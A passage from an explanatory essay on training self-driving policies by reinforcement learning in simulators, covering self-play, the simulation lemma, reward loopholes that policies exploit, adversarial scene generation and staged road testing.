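A learned world model can simulate how other cars respond to the learner. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, trained a network to predict each road user's next half-second of movement by choosing from 1,024 short movements. They then froze the network and used it as the simulator. If the learner pulls out, the network predicts how the other drivers will respond.

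The learner earns a reward for progress if it avoids a collision and −1 if it has one. A separate critic estimates whether a proposed movement will soon lead to a collision, for example within 2.5 seconds. If so, the planner generates another proposal, using the rejected one as an input. Guo and colleagues report over 20 per cent fewer collisions than other learned planners in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo recordings.

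Waymo announced its own learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. In August, the company described closed-loop simulation, in which surrounding traffic reacts to its car, as essential for reinforcement learning. It gave the example of practising for a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a motorway.

### Learning from copies of itself

Another way to get traffic that reacts is *self-play*, in which the same policy controls every road user and learns from all their experiences. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a driving policy without any recordings of human driving.

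The simulator, Gigaflow, has eight maps with 136 km of road, which it randomly stretches and mirrors. Up to 150 road users at a time try to reach random destinations. Each has its own size, from pedestrian to lorry, and its own weights for the rewards, so some are cautious while others run red lights. A road user can't observe anyone else's weights or destination, and has to cope with whatever the others do.

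Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors, and cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. This is about five times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by August 2026. Early in training, the simulated cars left their lanes and crashed. They learned to merge reliably past a blocked section of motorway only after about 90 million km. Even if crashes did no harm, physical cars could not learn this way because it would take far too long.

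Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy in three simulators it had not trained in, and it beat the best earlier result in each. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault, and attributed the rest to badly behaved simulated drivers or to scenes that began with a collision. Each scene lasts about eight seconds, so five collisions amount to about one every 20 hours of simulated driving.

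Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for American drivers. But every road user in that test was a copy of the policy with settings that put safety first, and driving among careful copies is easier than driving among people. The researchers state that their work took place entirely in simulation, largely left out perception, and can't support claims about physical cars until someone transfers the policy to one.

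Later work suggests the choice of partners matters a great deal. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), planners were trained by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. Their results among copies of themselves differed from their results among cars controlled by a standard car-following formula, and further training did not close the gap. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied reward weights with reducing this problem.

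More varied roads and a little human driving data also help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured at-fault collisions among cars that used the same kind of car-following formula. With self-play alone, the rate fell from 42.8 per cent after training on 10 maps to 5.8 per cent on 1,000 and 3.2 per cent on 10,000, but training on 50,000 did not lower it further. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data lowered the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8 per cent.

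*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies intended for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions in the researchers' own scenarios. But they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to make room. That reliance usually works in self-play because copies of the same policy drive the other vehicles.

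### Removing the collision penalty

Better training signals might let a car learn about danger without having to crash. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator. During training, a model that relates images to text compares the scene with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. When a detector finds something like a pedestrian near the road, a larger model examines several frames and describes the risk. The learner's reward depends on both assessments, but the finished policy drives without either model.

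In the harshest version of the test, the learner received no penalty for hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and the episode continued after the collision. Over three training runs, it hit such road users 476 times on average, compared with 556 and 608 for two other methods. Its count varied so much between runs (standard deviation 176) that the difference may be due to chance. On new routes, the policy succeeded half the time, compared with 57 per cent when it was trained with the penalty.

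The learner evidently learned something about driving from the warnings, even without a collision penalty. But it still had collisions during training, and it would have hit hundreds of people if it had trained on a road.

### Where companies let their cars explore

Companies say they do their trial and error in simulation. Waymo says closed-loop simulation makes reinforcement learning possible. It also uses an automatic critic to look for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving software, says it refines its driving through self-play on simulated experience, particularly of dangerous moments that are rare on the road.

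NVIDIA's AlpaGym software connects a driving model to the AlpaSim simulator so that the model can learn from the consequences of its own actions. The model drives through a set of scenes, AlpaGym scores the results, and the training software updates the model before it drives again. NVIDIA's guide presents this as a way to improve a model that has already learned from recordings.

RAD, a project of a Chinese university and Horizon Robotics, rejects training by trial and error on real roads because of its "prohibitive safety risks and operational costs". The cars in Ren and colleagues' takeover study did not explore either.

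None of these accounts describes a car learning by trying untested actions in public traffic, but companies don't publish everything, so it may still happen. The clearest exception is the academic project in which a vehicle learned to drive on the Tianjin campus. It had only 80,000 steps of experience, compared with Gigaflow's one trillion.

Premise 2 is therefore out of date as a claim about exploration. Developers still need physical cars to collect recordings and to test whether a policy works outside the simulator.

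### How far simulator errors can carry

The *reality gap* is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the road behaves. The *simulation lemma* bounds how much this gap can change the value of a policy.

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the real probability of the next state and P̂(s′ | s, a) the simulator's. Suppose that, for every state and action, the two never disagree by more than ε about the probability of any event. If the simulator calculates rewards correctly and they lie between 0 and R, then for every policy π

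|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

V is the policy's expected total reward on the road, V̂ is the same quantity in the simulator, and γ again discounts later rewards.

For collisions over a trip of T steps, there is a simpler version:

|P(collision on the road) − P(collision in the simulator)| ≤ T × ε

This is because when the road and the simulator start from the same state, we can match their random outcomes at each step so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. They then agree throughout the trip, so that either both cars crash or neither does, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is at least 1 − Tε.

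Suppose a policy never crashes in the simulator, and ε is 0.0001. A mile at 30 mph takes two minutes, or 1,200 decisions at ten a second. The lemma guarantees only that the policy will crash on at most 1,200 × 0.0001, or 12 per cent, of one-mile trips. To guarantee the human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, ε would have to be below about 1.7 in a billion.

This is a worst case, in which every disagreement could cause a crash. The real difference is usually much smaller, because most disagreements would only put the car a few centimetres to one side, and a car that keeps replanning can correct for that.

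But nobody can assume that ε is small enough. Even if engineers could recognise every disagreement between the simulator and the road, they would need about 1.8 billion moments without one, by the rule of three, to show that ε was this small. That is 1.5 million miles, the same distance they would need to show directly that the car crashed no more often than a human driver. And those miles would test the simulator only in the situations the car happened to meet.

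### Training seeks out the simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate on average can still mislead a learner. Suppose it models 999 of 1,000 routes through a junction correctly, and on the other one the car can cut across a kerb without damage and save three seconds. A policy that chose routes at random would take the faulty one about once in a thousand trips, but reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best, so the trained policy might take it every time.

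Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator that let the wheels go from full left to full right in a single step, which no real steering system can do. A policy that learned to use this would weave from side to side on a physical car, so they added a penalty of 2 points for each such reversal.

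One policy was trained to overtake on a simulated race track with 15 other cars, then transferred without further training to a physical car at one-tenth scale. The best version had learned from 60 million samples of driving against oncoming traffic. At a small model junction, with another car approaching at 1 metre per second, it avoided a collision in 8 of 10 trials when the other car came from the right, 7 of 10 from the left and 6 of 10 head-on. A conventional planner avoided a collision in 7, 6 and 1 trials respectively. These results show that a policy can carry over from simulation to a physical vehicle, but they come from a model car at walking pace, in conditions very different from emergency braking at 50 km/h.

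Policies can also exploit the scoring. AlpaGym's example reward gives a weight of 1 to progress and −10 to a collision. If progress is measured as the share of the route completed, a risky manoeuvre that gains a tenth of the route raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of a collision. NVIDIA calls this reward a deliberately simple starting point and recommends adding terms for failures that engineers observe. The Tartu policies exploited a loophole at traffic-light stop lines, and one of the methods that Huang and colleagues tested avoided every collision by driving at an average of 0.08 km/h.

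Engineers can remove a fault once they notice it. They can also add random variation to the simulator, as Gigaflow does to vehicle movements and observations, so that no trick works every time. Penalties for departing from human driving, as in the studies by Lu and Guo and their colleagues, keep the policy away from many undiscovered faults, but also from unusual solutions that would work.

### Why rare events are hardest to simulate

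A learned simulator is likely to be least accurate where it had the fewest training examples. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so the 100,000 miles that Lu and colleagues recorded would contain about 0.2 crashes at that rate. A network trained on such recordings would learn a lot about ordinary lane changes but almost nothing about what drivers do in the last second before an impact.

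Hand-written physics has a different weakness. Lu et al. and the first RAD study both use a simple vehicle model in which the tyres never slide sideways. The model is accurate enough for normal driving, but a policy trained with it gets no practice on ice. The training record would not show this gap, because the simulated car cannot skid.

Engineers can make dangerous scenes more frequent. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to create scenes that are difficult for the current policy. It works as follows:

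1. The network examines a scene together with signals from inside the driving policy, and selects the road users that matter most.
2. It changes their speed or the moment when they appear, or alters the learner's own starting state.
3. The policy drives through the original scene and the changed one.
4. A threat score compares the two drives, using the time to collision, the distance to other road users and to the road edge, and whether the car crashed or left the road.
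5. The network learns to make changes that raise this score, and the most threatening scenes go into the training set.

A sudden cut-in that is difficult for a new policy may be easy for a mature one, so the simulated scenes change as the policy improves. After driving about 4 million simulated km, the policy avoided at-fault collisions in 96.7 per cent of cases in the harder stage of a standard test, 2.2 percentage points better than the previous best.

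Simulation largely solves the rarity problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described. If the simulator puts a dangerous event into one trip in a hundred, a batch of 1,000 trips will contain about ten examples.

Making a simulated scene more frequent doesn't make it more accurate. If simulated children always run straight across the road, a thousand more of them won't teach the car about a child who stops halfway and turns back. Changing speed and timing only produces new combinations of what the simulator already contains.

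Generated scenes also don't show how often the car will crash on the road, because that depends on how often such scenes occur there, which only road data can show. Suppose the car crashes in 1 per cent of generated cut-ins. If such cut-ins happen once every 1,000 miles on the road, that is one crash per 100,000 miles, but if they happen once every 10,000 miles, it is one per million.

### What still has to happen on the road

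Engineers can do some of the remaining work on a closed track. They can measure how the real car brakes on a wet surface, use the results to correct the simulator, and stage a pedestrian crossing with a dummy. But they can't stage the full variety of ordinary traffic, so a policy that has passed its simulated and track tests eventually has to drive among people.

The evidence that simulator-trained policies drive well on real roads is still thin. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a policy trained on simulated images can drive from real-world observations after a light adaptation of its perception. RAD-2's developers drove it in complex city traffic and report that it felt safer and smoother, but how safe a ride feels is weak evidence about rare crashes. Ren and colleagues caution that improvements in simulated scenes may not fully carry over to real vehicles.

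Supervised driving helps engineers find problems that did not appear in simulation. In Ren and colleagues' takeover recordings, 36 per cent of the problems involved navigation, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent avoiding obstacles. Engineers can reconstruct such moments, train the policy on them in simulation, and release a new version.

*Staged release* limits the harm if the new version is worse than expected. Suppose the new version has a fault that injures somebody every 100,000 miles. In a fleet that drives a million miles a week, it would injure about ten people in the first week. If the company first tries it for 10,000 miles, the expected number of injuries is 0.1. But a small trial is weak evidence. After 10,000 miles without an injury, the company can use the rule of three to exclude only rates above about one in 3,300 miles.

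Some regulators require stages too. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. These stages depend on who is in the car and who may use it, so they don't distinguish a policy that is exploring from one that is fixed. Other places have required much less, including Arizona at the time of the Tempe crash.

Whether these miles count as learning-time risk depends on what counts as training. The car isn't trying random actions, so the danger specific to exploration is gone. But if engineers use its mistakes to produce the next version, its releases are the policies π₁, π₂, … π_N in the definition of safety during learning, and each must be safe enough for the people around it. The Uber car in Tempe was running one such release. By that definition, supervised testing and the early stages of a release are still part of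 learning and carry its risk.
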